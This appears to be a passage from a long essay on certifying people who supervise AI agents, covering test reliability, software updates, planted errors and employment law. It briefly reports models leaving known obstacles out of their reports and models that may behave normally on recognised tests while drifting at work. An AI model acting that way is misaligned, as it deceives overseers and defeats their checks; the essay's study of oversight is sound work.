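Wang and colleagues used an AI model to find the evidence, giving it the complete record of each run and the information that the run had failed. Evidence that is obvious in hindsight may be very hard to notice for someone watching 20 agents, so a recording needs the same blind trial by experienced supervisors as any other scenario.

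### How much of a score is luck

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and others set out in full in 1972, separates the variation in test scores by source. A certifier can use it to work out whether a test needs more scenarios, more runs of each scenario, or recordings. The simplest version for a supervisor's test has three sources of variation.

- **Person:** some candidates are better supervisors than others. The test exists to measure this.
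- **Person by scenario:** one candidate is good at frozen images and poor at overloads, and another is the reverse, so their ranking depends on which scenarios they get.
- **Run:** the AI acts differently each time, or the candidate happens to be looking the wrong way.

The theory measures each source as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in candidates' average scores that comes from real differences between them:

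coefficient = person ÷ (person + person by scenario ÷ number of scenarios + run ÷ total number of runs)

A coefficient of 1 would mean that the test ranks candidates without error, and 0 that it ranks them by chance. As an illustration, suppose that scores go up to 100 and the variances are 60 for person, 90 for person by scenario, and 150 for run. If each candidate does six live scenarios once,

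coefficient = 60 ÷ (60 + 90 ÷ 6 + 150 ÷ 6) = 60 ÷ (60 + 15 + 25) = 0.60

| Test | Sessions per candidate | Coefficient | Typical error in a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six live scenarios, once each | 6 | 0.60 | 6.3 points |
| Six live scenarios, three times each | 18 | 0.72 | 4.8 points |
| Eighteen live scenarios, once each | 18 | 0.82 | 3.7 points |
| Six recorded runs | 6 | 0.80 | 3.9 points |

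The two tests with 18 sessions take equally long, but the one with 18 different scenarios is clearly better. Repeating a scenario three times averages out chance differences between runs, but a candidate who happens to be bad at that scenario will do badly each time. However many times each candidate repeated the same six scenarios, the coefficient could not rise above 60 ÷ (60 + 15), or 0.80.

To estimate the variances, a certifier can give a trial group the same scenarios at least twice, with small changes so that people can't rely on remembering the answers. Differences between one person's attempts at a scenario show the effect of the run. Exam designers use the same method for other sources of variation. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separates the effects of the writer, the task and the person or AI that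 marks the essay. A supervisor's test would also need to account for the examiner's effect if examiners grade part of it by judgement.

### What recording removes and what it costs

In the table, six recorded runs rank candidates as well as a thousand repeats of the six live scenarios, because every candidate sees the AI do exactly the same things. A recording may be unusually hard, but it is equally hard for everyone, so it does not affect their ranking.

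The 0.80 is the best case, since it assumes that all the variation between runs comes from the AI. The candidate's own performance also varies, and recording can't remove that variation. If it accounts for 50 of the 150, the coefficient for six recorded runs is 60 ÷ (60 + 15 + 50 ÷ 6), or 0.72. Running the six live scenarios three times each gives the same coefficient but takes three times as long.

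The benefit also depends on everyone seeing the same recordings, but then candidates can easily tell each other what to expect. If the certifier uses different recordings for each form of the test, luck will affect scores again unless the forms are equally difficult. Equal difficulty matters even more for a certificate than for a ranking, because a fixed pass mark is unfair to anyone who gets a harder form.

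A recording shows only one of the many things the AI could have done. Candidates who do well on six recordings may have been lucky in which six the certifier chose, and they have not shown that they can handle a system that responds to them. A sensible test would use recordings for most of the questions about whether something is wrong, and add a few live or scripted sessions in which candidates have to fix the problem.

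*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to tests of AI agents and shows that a test's reliability depends heavily on the conclusion drawn from it. Each agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Across nine benchmarks, the coefficient was at least 0.94 for ranking particular combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of scaffold. Because the data included so few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

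A certificate that covers several versions of a system has the same weakness if the certifier tests candidates on only one. Suppose candidates also differ in how well they cope with each version, with an illustrative variance of 30. The coefficient for 18 live scenarios on one version then falls from 0.82 to 60 ÷ (60 + 30 + 13.3), or 0.58. More scenarios on that version could not raise it above 0.67. Splitting the 18 scenarios between two versions gives 0.68 with no extra test time.

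### When a better AI makes supervision worse

A supervisor learns where a system tends to go wrong and looks there. An update can reduce the number of errors but move the remaining ones to places where the supervisor doesn't look. In this invented example, a person reviews 1,000 pieces of an agent's work before and after an update.

| | Errors | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50 | 45 (90%) | 5 |
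| New version, familiar kinds of error | 10 | 9 (90%) | 1 |
| New version, unfamiliar kinds of error | 20 | 3 (15%) | 17 |
| New version, total | 30 | 12 (40%) | 18 |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors, but more than three times as many get past the supervisor as before. To miss no more errors than before, the supervisor would have to catch 25 of the 30, or 83%. The supervisor is still just as good at finding familiar errors, so repeating the original test would not reveal the problem.

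Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, produced this effect in an online game. An AI judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its verdict, winning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the true answer and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and players could learn the pattern in its errors, which might be that it was always wrong about blue squares.

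After 75 of the 150 rounds, some players received a more accurate AI, which was right 85% of the time. Their scores improved if the new AI made errors only on some of the objects that had confused the old one, such as small blue squares. If it made errors on new kinds of object, they did worse than people who had kept the less accurate AI. Scores settled again as players learned the new pattern. But players saw the result after every round, whereas a supervisor may not hear about a silent failure for weeks, so relearning at work could take much longer.

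Bansal and colleagues propose measuring how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

The researchers trained simple models on real data about crime, credit and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The larger training set made every model better on the standard measure, but compatibility with the earlier version ranged from 40% to 76%. A mature product would probably change less between versions. The researchers also found that developers can train a model to avoid new errors, often with little loss of accuracy at first, so an employer could ask its supplier to do this.

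A high compatibility score can be falsely reassuring when errors are rare. In the example with 1,000 pieces of work, if the 20 unfamiliar errors all fall on cases the old version got right, compatibility is 930 ÷ 950, or 98%, yet the supervisor misses more than three times as many errors as before. A certifier should therefore ask what share of the remaining errors are unfamiliar, which here is two-thirds.

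Current models change between versions in ways that matter to supervisors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that two new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A supervisor who has learned to treat a report that mentions no obstacles as good news would need to start checking more of the work directly.

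### Telling supervisors what changed

People often don't notice that an update has made a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls in a simple computer game. Some of the updates that resulted from these corrections made the agent worse, and the researchers told participants that this could happen. After each update, three of the four groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

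People who watched both versions play the board they had given feedback on chose correctly for 42% of the harmful updates, compared with 73% for people who watched a board where the two versions' scores differed most. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking supervisors whether a briefing was helpful is a poor way to check it.

A briefing should therefore show the cases where the old and new versions differ most, including those where the new one is worse. Release notes that list only improvements could strengthen the wrong expectation. However, the participants were not experts, and they were choosing the better version of a game agent, which is much easier than spotting an agent's errors among hundreds of correct actions. The experiment supports this kind of briefing but does not show that a briefing can replace a test.

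### Deciding whether an update needs a retest

The sample certificate for robotaxi agents covers only version 8 of the driving software. If read strictly, it would expire with every update, and a company that updates its cars monthly would spend much of its time retesting people. The certifier can instead sort updates by four things that affect the supervisor's job. The response depends on which change falls furthest to the right in the table.

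| What changed | No action | Briefing | Short retest | Full retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Same kinds, about as common | A known kind becomes rarer or somewhat more common | A new kind appears, or a known kind stops raising an alert | Most errors are new in kind |
| Interface | Colours or wording that do not affect decisions | A control moves | A failure looks different on the screen | New console |
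| Authority | None | The system asks permission more often | The system can take a reversible action without asking | The system can take an irreversible action without asking, or the supervisor gains a major new control, such as remote driving |
| Operating area | None | More streets like the present ones | One new hazard, such as trams | Different traffic rules or regular snow |

A short retest covers only the affected failures and takes perhaps an hour. Its length is limited by the need for enough seeded errors of the new kind to tell a capable supervisor from a lucky one. To save time, the company could first brief a sample of certified supervisors and test them on the new version. If 20 of them face three new errors each and catch nearly all 60, the company has a reasonable case for briefing the rest without retesting them. If they catch half, everyone needs training and a retest.

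The same update can affect supervisors differently. Suppose a robotaxi company lets its cars cross dark junctions without asking for confirmation. A remote agent who only answers requests has one fewer kind of request to handle. For someone who monitors the cars continuously, an unsafe crossing that used to begin with a request is now a silent failure, and the table requires at least a short retest.

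To find out whether the errors have changed, the company can run the old and new versions on the same cases and have people classify what each gets wrong. But an error that affects one case in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in 500 cases, and the company would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Any practical comparison will miss some new errors, so a company should release a large update to part of its fleet first and watch for unfamiliar failures.

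During a gradual release, one person may supervise the old and new versions in the same shift. The console should show which version each system is running, and the retest should mix the versions if the supervisor will face a mix on the job.

Retesting can also reduce safety by delaying an update. If a new version prevents serious crashes, keeping it off the road until every supervisor has passed a retest may do more harm than its unfamiliar errors would. The company could release an urgent fix after a briefing, give each supervisor fewer systems for a while, and complete the retests within a few weeks. But it should have to explain this choice to someone outside the team that wants to ship the update, since that team has an incentive to understate how much has changed.

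### How pilots move between aircraft variants

Airlines have long faced a similar problem. A pilot licensed for one variant of an aircraft may need differences training, which covers only what is different, before flying another. The FAA sorts the differences into five levels. Level A requires only self-study, such as reading a bulletin, and level B a lesson, often on a computer. Levels C and D require practice on training devices. Level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself, and usually a new licence for the type. The FAA sets separate levels for training, for checking pilots, and for recent practice.

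This is close to the four responses in the table, with the advantage that a regulator decides the level before pilots fly the new variant. But the decision depends on an accurate list of differences, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The FAA put the change from the previous 737 to the MAX at level B, so pilots could switch after a computer-based course. The course did not mention MCAS, new software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA required simulator training before airlines could fly the MAX again.

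Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, which would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, it admitted that its employees had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA group that set the training level. An employer that buys an AI system has good reason to compare the versions itself instead of accepting the supplier's description of what changed.

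Differences training suits aircraft because a new variant appears every few years and then changes little. A regulator could not hold a board meeting for every monthly release of driving software, but it could approve the table of triggers in advance and inspect how the company applied it.

### Licensing the person and the system together

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different approach for systems whose behaviour may change as they learn. An authority would license a system for particular tasks in particular conditions, and in many cases the licence would cover a team of people and machines. The licence would be based on explicit claims, the evidence for each claim, and an argument that connects them. Tate, Grier and colleagues work for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises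 the US government.

The licence would expand as evidence accumulates. In their example, a reconnaissance drone that struggles in wind and around obstacles might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground. It could then be licensed separately for stronger winds and for obstructed ground, but not for both together until someone had tested the combination. A company could widen a supervisor's certificate in the same way, adding a second city or more drones once evidence supports it.

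When the system changes, the authority would repeat tests to check that the old evidence still holds. Tate and colleagues suggest these tests could be "periodic, or event-driven, or both". Software would also compare the system's decisions with a model of what it should do, and a growing mismatch could trigger a recall. If a system becomes less dependable after learning, its operator might restore an earlier state.

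This approach is useful because it makes the joint claim explicit. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, compares it to the limits on a car and its driver, since neither the car's roadworthiness certificate nor the driver's licence permits every use. If the AI changes, the evidence about the pair may no longer hold even though the person has not changed, as in the example with 18 missed errors.

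However, the 2016 report is a proposal, not a finished method, and it concluded that existing testing methods were not yet good enough to support the use of autonomous systems that learn. A model of correct behaviour is also difficult to write for open-ended work such as programming. Licensing every combination separately would quickly become unmanageable, because 40 supervisors, three software versions and two consoles make 240 combinations. A company would have to test representative combinations and use differences training for the rest.

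### Changes that nobody announces

All of these procedures depend on the company knowing about the change. A company that rents a model over the internet may not know, because the supplier can alter the model, its instructions or its safety filters without changing the name. Some suppliers let customers choose a fixed, dated version, and a company should choose one wherever supervisors' certificates depend on the model. The contract can also require the supplier to tell the company about any change to the parts that the customer can't hold constant, and when it will retire the old version.

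The company can check for unannounced changes by giving the model the same set of cases every week. Because answers vary between runs, a single changed answer is weak evidence of an update. If a model normally makes about 10 errors on 200 cases, and the errors occur independently, it will make 17 or more by chance in about one week in 50. Setting the limit at 17 would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year. The check should also compare the kinds of error, because the count alone would miss an update that replaced 10 familiar errors with 10 unfamiliar ones.

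A model that recognises the weekly cases as a test may behave normally on them while its behaviour at work changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this the "blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and measures it without claiming to remove it. The company should therefore also watch its ordinary records, including how often agents ask for help, what they ask about, and how often supervisors overrule them. A sudden change in any of these is worth investigating, although the cause may be something other than the model, such as the weather or a new customer.

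Gradual drift is harder to catch because no single week looks unusual. A system may learn from its work, or the problems it needs help with may change, as they did at Motional. Many small updates can have the same effect. If each monthly update replaces 5% of the kinds of error a supervisor knows, each may look too minor for a retest, but after a year about 46% of the original kinds will be gone.

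The company should therefore compare each new version with the one on which the supervisor last passed a test, not only with last month's. In this example, the difference would reach 10% after about two months and 26% after six, and the company could decide in advance how large a difference requires a retest. A fixed expiry date, like Waymo's six months, is still useful because it guards against changes that the comparisons miss and limits how far the supervisor's skills can fade between tests.

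## Checking whether passing predicts safe supervision

Passing the test shows what someone can do for a few hours in a simulator, but the employer needs to know what they will do on a night shift five months later. To find out whether the test predicts this, the employer has to compare scores with performance at work. That is hard because serious failures are rare and because people who fail the test never do the job.

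### Four steps from a performance to a certificate

The psychologist Michael Kane has argued since 1992 that checking a test means finding evidence for the reasoning that leads from a candidate's performance to a decision about them. Kane divides that reasoning into steps, each resting on an assumption that could be false. The table applies these steps to a supervisor of delivery drones.

| Step | What the company assumes | Evidence that would break it |
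|---|---|---|
| From the performance to a score | The score reflects what the candidate noticed and did | Examiners disagree about the same recording, or a candidate who orders every drone to hover scores well |
| From the score to expected performance on similar tests | The candidate would do about as well with other scenarios, runs and examiners | Many people's results change on a second form |
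| From similar tests to the job | People who do better on the tests catch more failures on shift | High scorers miss as many failures at work as low scorers |
| From the job to the decision | Certifying only those above the pass mark is better than the alternatives | Retraining everyone, or adding an alert, prevents more harm for the same money |

Suppose a candidate catches 17 of 20 silent failures, two examiners agree on the 17, and the candidate catches 16 on another form of the test. The first two steps then look sound, but the company still doesn't know whether this person catches failures on the job at three in the morning. Evidence for one step can't make up for missing evidence for another, and most companies will have far more evidence for the first two because the test produces it automatically.

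The third step can fail because the test omits part of the job. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers do two of their four kinds of oversight before an agent starts work, when they set its limits and plan with it. A test that gives candidates only finished code would miss both. A certifier can find such gaps by comparing the test with the job analysis.

The step can also fail when the test covers the right tasks but people behave differently at work. The radiologists described earlier missed far more cancers in their normal workload than in a test session with the same X-rays. Comparing the test with the job on paper would not have revealed this, so somebody has to measure performance on the job.

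The last step depends on costs and values as well as prediction. If certified supervisors catch 80% of failures and candidates who failed the test would have caught 78%, the test predicts performance, but a company that turned away a third of its candidates for a difference that small would probably do better to spend the money on improving its alerts.

### Why accidents are a poor yardstick

The obvious check is whether people with high scores have fewer incidents. Suppose a company has 100 supervisors who work a total of 160,000 hours a year, with one incident every 10,000 hours, or 16 a year. The 50 supervisors with the lower scores have 11 of these incidents, and the other 50 have five.

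The low scorers had 11 incidents and the high scorers had 5, but this difference could easily be chance. If scores had nothing to do with incidents and both groups worked the same hours, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either group. Sixteen coin tosses split 11 to 5 or more unevenly about 21% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.21).

Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%, which here requires a split of at least 13 to 3. Even if low scorers had incidents at twice the rate of high scorers, a year with 16 incidents would produce such a split only about one time in six. If the true ratio were 11 to 5, the company would need about 56 incidents for an 80% chance of a clear result. Collecting that many would take three and a half years, and with monthly updates the drones' software would have changed about 42 times by then.

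Incidents also depend on much more than the supervisor. A manager may assign the best supervisors to the hardest districts, which would make good supervisors look accident-prone. Some incidents happen too fast for anyone to prevent, like the seven rear-end crashes that Sherry and Bashatah judged unavoidable. And a supervisor may miss a drone descending at the wrong address but have no incident on record because the drone happened to land on an empty lawn.

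A company can't learn much from the number of incidents, but it should still investigate each one, because a single case can reveal a failure that the test didn't include.

### The people who failed

A company that certifies only those who pass never learns how well the others would have supervised. It can only compare people who did well on the test with people who did very well, and this narrower range makes a useful test look like a poor predictor of safe supervision.

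During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces avoided this problem by sending 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. The psychologist Robert Thorndike reported in 1949 that the men's combined test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among the 136 men who would have met the standard used later in the war, the correlation was only 0.18. If the air force had trained only those 136, it would have concluded that its tests barely predicted success.

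A company should not put people who have just failed the supervision test in charge of a fleet. But it can let those who narrowly failed work some shifts beside a certified supervisor who has the final say, and record what each notices before the two talk. It can also give a new test to existing staff before the results count. They are a selected group too, since the worst have usually left, and they may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count.

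Statistical formulas can estimate what the correlation would have been without the selection. They assume that the pattern among people who passed continues below the pass mark, and the company does not know whether it does.

### Checking people during ordinary work

An in-service check is a test given during ordinary work, often without warning. The company might mix seeded errors into a supervisor's real work, or have a second person review a random sample of decisions. Such reviews are fairly easy for on-request supervision, because someone can grade the answer to each request later. Waymo already measures whether its agents' answers are correct.

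Planted errors provide far more data than accidents. If each of the 100 supervisors gets two a week for 48 weeks, the company has 9,600 results in a year instead of 16. Suppose the higher-scoring half catch 80% and the lower-scoring half catch 70%. Even if individuals within each half typically vary by 10 percentage points, the margin of error on the 10-point gap is about four points, so the company could be confident that test scores are related to catching planted errors.

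The checks would also distort the job less than a test does. If real silent failures occur once every 50 hours, each supervisor meets about 32 a year. Planting another 96 a year would make silent failures four times as common as in normal work, compared with 250 times as common in the two-hour session with ten silent failures.

Planted errors are still a substitute for real ones. If the same team writes the certification test and the in-service checks, high scorers may do well on both because they have learned how that team thinks. The company can guard against this by taking some planted errors from recent logs that the test writers have not seen. It can also check whether fewer real errors are later found in work approved by people who catch more planted ones.

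Mitchell and colleagues suggest a more immediate use for planted errors. If the person overseeing an agent misses one, the employer can respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. This makes sense when someone who usually catches nine in ten misses three in a row late in a shift, but a single miss is very weak evidence of a problem.

### False guns in real luggage

Airports have the longest experience with planted errors. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who press the button for a suspected threat then see a message that the image was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed one. For checked luggage, which screeners often inspect from another room, the software can show a stored image of a whole bag that isn't there.

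Airports use the results to train screeners and to identify those who miss too many threats. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether the results were good enough to judge individuals. They concluded that an airport needs to combine a lot of data for each screener, use a large library of threats representative of those screeners should find, and account for differences in difficulty. A knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to recognise than a pistol lying flat.

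Measuring a screener's detection rate accurately takes a lot of data. A screener whose true rate is 80% will often score anywhere from 64% to 96% on 25 inserted threats. With 400 threats, the likely range narrows to between 76% and 84%. An airport that disciplines screeners over one month's results may be punishing them for bad luck.

Realism is another weakness. In 2022, Robin Riz à Porta, Yanik Sterchi and Adrian Schwaninger asked screeners to rate a sample of the images. The screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic, either because the picture had visible flaws or because no one would pack a bag that way. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, a high score partly measures how well they recognise images made by the software. A drone supervisor could likewise learn to recognise planted failures if they always began on the hour or involved a drone with an odd serial number.

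Nobody can check the results against real attacks either, because real bombs almost never arrive. Covert tests, in which an investigator carries a fake weapon through the checkpoint, are closer to a real attack. ABC News reported in June 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts. In those cases, a screener may have recognised nothing, a colleague may have searched the passenger badly, or the equipment may have been poor. Unlike threat images, which test whether one person can recognise a threat, covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, so they can't easily show who or what was at fault.

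An employer that plants errors in its own system also needs someone whose job is to analyse the results. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, did not have complete data from its threat images.

### Planting errors when the systems are live

Unlike an image of a gun, a planted error in a drone's flight plan could hurt somebody, so the error must exist only on the supervisor's screen or in a copy of the work that can't reach users.

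| Job | What the supervisor sees | What keeps it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Answering robotaxi requests | A recorded request in the normal queue | The answer goes to a simulator, and no car is waiting for it |
| Watching delivery drones | An extra drone that exists only on the map | Orders to that drone go to a simulator, and route planning ignores it |
| Reviewing coding agents | A change with a known defect | Software blocks the change from release even if the supervisor approves it |

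An error planted to test the supervisor can distract them from a real problem. The software should withdraw the planted error as soon as something urgent happens. It should also avoid planting errors when the queue is long, so the company will learn little from in-service checks about how people handle overload. It has to keep testing that in a simulator.

The software must also reliably identify a planted error as a test. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb on the X-ray screen. It was a test image, but the software failed to display the message identifying it as one. The authorities halted security screening for about two hours while they searched for the suspected bomb. A drone company should make sure that the message appears before a supervisor can call the fire brigade, and have someone on duty who can confirm within seconds whether a failure is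 planted.

Mistaking a real failure for a fake one would be worse than the reverse. A supervisor who sees two fake failures a week may assume that a strange real one is fake too, and delay. Supervisors should treat every failure as real until the software identifies it as fake, and the company should score any delay as it would in a real failure.

Planted errors can also contaminate the AI system's training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when developers train a system on people's approvals, tired or careless approvals teach it the wrong behavior. If a supervisor approves a planted defect and the approval is used for training, the company teaches its agent to make that error. The company should label planted cases and remove them from the data before any training.

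Supervisors should know that the checks exist, roughly how often they come, and what the employer may do with the results. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data in performance reviews. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to push it up. If a bonus depends on catching planted errors, supervisors will look for signs of planting. A company that wants honest data should use results for training first, and let them affect someone's certificate only after a full retest and enough cases to rule out bad luck.

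### When an employer must show that a test is job-related

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires an employer to justify a test only if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excludes people of a particular race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The person bringing a claim must first show that the test causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that excludes fewer people.

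The main federal guidance on meeting that burden is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). It covers hiring, promotion and keeping a job, as well as certification where federal employment law applies to it. Its best-known provision is the four-fifths rule. If 96 of 120 men (80%) and 48 of 80 women (60%) pass a supervisor test, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Because this is below four-fifths, agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, although they usually look at the whole selection process before examining a single test. The Guidelines also allow for small samples, since a gap between eight of ten and three of five means very little.

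An employer whose test has such an impact can defend it with any of three kinds of evidence.

- **Criterion-related:** scores are related to an important part of job performance, such as the share of planted errors that people catch at work.
- **Content:** the test represents important parts of the job, as a realistic session with 20 drones might.
- **Construct:** the test measures a characteristic, such as the ability to divide attention, that is important for doing the job well.

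Content evidence is probably the easiest kind to gather for a company that built its scenarios from a job analysis. But it mainly supports the claim that the test resembles the work, which is not enough for Kane's third step. For criterion-related evidence, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), employers should first determine whether a study is feasible, including how many people it would need to be meaningful. Sixteen incidents among 100 supervisors would be too few.

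Other provisions of the Guidelines also fit this job well. Employers should generally avoid rejecting people for lacking skills they could learn in a brief orientation, if doing so has an adverse impact. A test that fails candidates because they can't find the hover button would therefore be hard to defend. A company that buys a test from another firm can rely on that firm's study only if people in the job studied and in its own job have substantially the same major duties, according to the text at FindLaw. So a study of robotaxi agents who answer requests would be a poor defence for a test of people who monitor drones continuously. Under the Guidelines, a study has no fixed lifetime, but changes in the job can make it outdated.

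The federal government is now dismantling this guidance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out the reasons in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026). Its lawyers argue that liability based on effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, that tests are "presumptively job-related", and that an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. They also object to the paperwork, counting 34 essential documentation requirements for a criterion-related study and 19 for a content study.

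Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies reject this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they say Supreme Court decisions over many years have allowed the law's rules on intentional discrimination and disparate impact to operate together. SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, argues in its statement *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) that scrapping the Guidelines without a replacement would undermine hiring on merit.

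On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent a final rule for White House review that would rescind the main parts of its version of the Uniform Guidelines. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the agency expected the rule to take effect in January 2027, and that its version remains in place for private employers until then. The Labor Department's version ends on 26 October. Title VII does not change, so workers can still sue. States such as New Jersey and Illinois are also strengthening their own rules. An employer that drops its validation work may therefore have to defend its test in court with less evidence.

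A company should also settle whether its test is sound before it knows who passed. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

Under European Union law, a neutral requirement that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law has no four-fifths rule and no standard list of validity studies, so national courts judge each case. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court said that Greece could achieve its aim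 in a less harmful way by testing candidates' physical ability. If requiring every supervisor to have an engineering degree disproportionately excluded one group, the same reasoning would favour testing whether candidates notice failures instead.

Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, reduces American law to whether a screening device measures "what the job requires". Burrows chaired the EEOC and opposes the current changes, but an employer who agrees with the Justice Department has the same practical reason to ask the question, because a court's presumption that a test is job-related won't help anyone notice a drone above a playground.

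### Coaching, and examiners whom the operator pays

Training for a test is good if it teaches the job. It becomes a problem when people learn the particular scenarios instead, as the Boeing 747 pilots seem to have done with the emergencies they knew from training. This can happen even if trainers don't cheat, because a trainer who hears every month that candidates failed on the frozen image will naturally spend more time on frozen images.

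A certifier can look for coaching by mixing new scenarios with old ones of similar difficulty. If candidates catch 90% of the old failures but only 65% of the new ones, they have probably learned the old scenarios. The same problem is likely if the pass rate rises while supervisors catch no more failures in the in-service checks. The remedy is to keep a large bank of scenarios and replace them regularly, because they rarely stay secret in a workplace where everyone takes the test every six months.

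An outside examiner whom the operator chooses and pays has an incentive to pass people, because an examiner who fails too many may lose the contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

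The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a drone supervisor, unless the examiner records the session. With recordings, a regulator could pay a second examiner to regrade a random tenth, including some clear passes. That would cost much less than having government staff run every test, and it would give the operator's own examiners a reason to grade honestly.

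### Blame for a job that nobody can do

Everything so far assumes that a good enough supervisor could do the job. If nobody could, a certificate may do harm, because after an accident the employer can cite it as evidence that the supervisor was competent and conclude that they must have been careless.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but this showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. They then cut back the emergency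 cooling.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' actions had made it serious. But it also blamed their training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room, and the industry's failure to learn from an earlier incident. The operators held government licences, but their qualifications had not made up for a misleading control panel.

Ben Green (2022) makes a broader version of the argument. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. Green would require agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to let the public review their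 evidence.

This is a serious objection to relying on a certificate alone. An example with invented results shows how it could apply to the drone company. Suppose the company requires supervisors to catch at least 90% of the drones that descend at a wrong address.

| Arrangement | Average supervisor catches | Best tenth catch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 drones, present console | 52% | 68% |
| 10 drones, present console | 70% | 85% |
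| 20 drones, console that compares the landing site with the order | 96% | 99% |

With the present console, even the best tenth of supervisors fall short with either number of drones. The new alert fixes this, whereas no pass mark, training course or selection method would. The company would never have discovered that by testing and ranking candidates on one arrangement. It has to validate the people, interface, AI system and workload together, and change the arrangement if trained people can't manage it.

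### What Cummings means by human certification

Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and an engineer whose work on supervising drones appears earlier, argues for certification in "Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?" (*Technology and Society*, 2019). She does not mean a test for operators, so the article does not take the other side, although its title seems to.

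Cummings doubts that a person who watches a weapon in its last seconds has meaningful control over it. Even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and stress and time pressure make errors likely. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates long before the aircraft took off. Cummings therefore wants two things certified beforehand. A senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military buyer would then have to prove that the weapon identifies targets better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings would also end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

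This supports Elish's concern more than it answers it, because it moves the burden of proof from the person at the screen to those who design and buy the system. Cummings expects more of people than Green does, and thinks they can exercise real judgement if they do it early, with time and good information. At a robotaxi company, that would mean deciding in advance whether cars may cross dark junctions without human approval, and holding the company to account for the decision.

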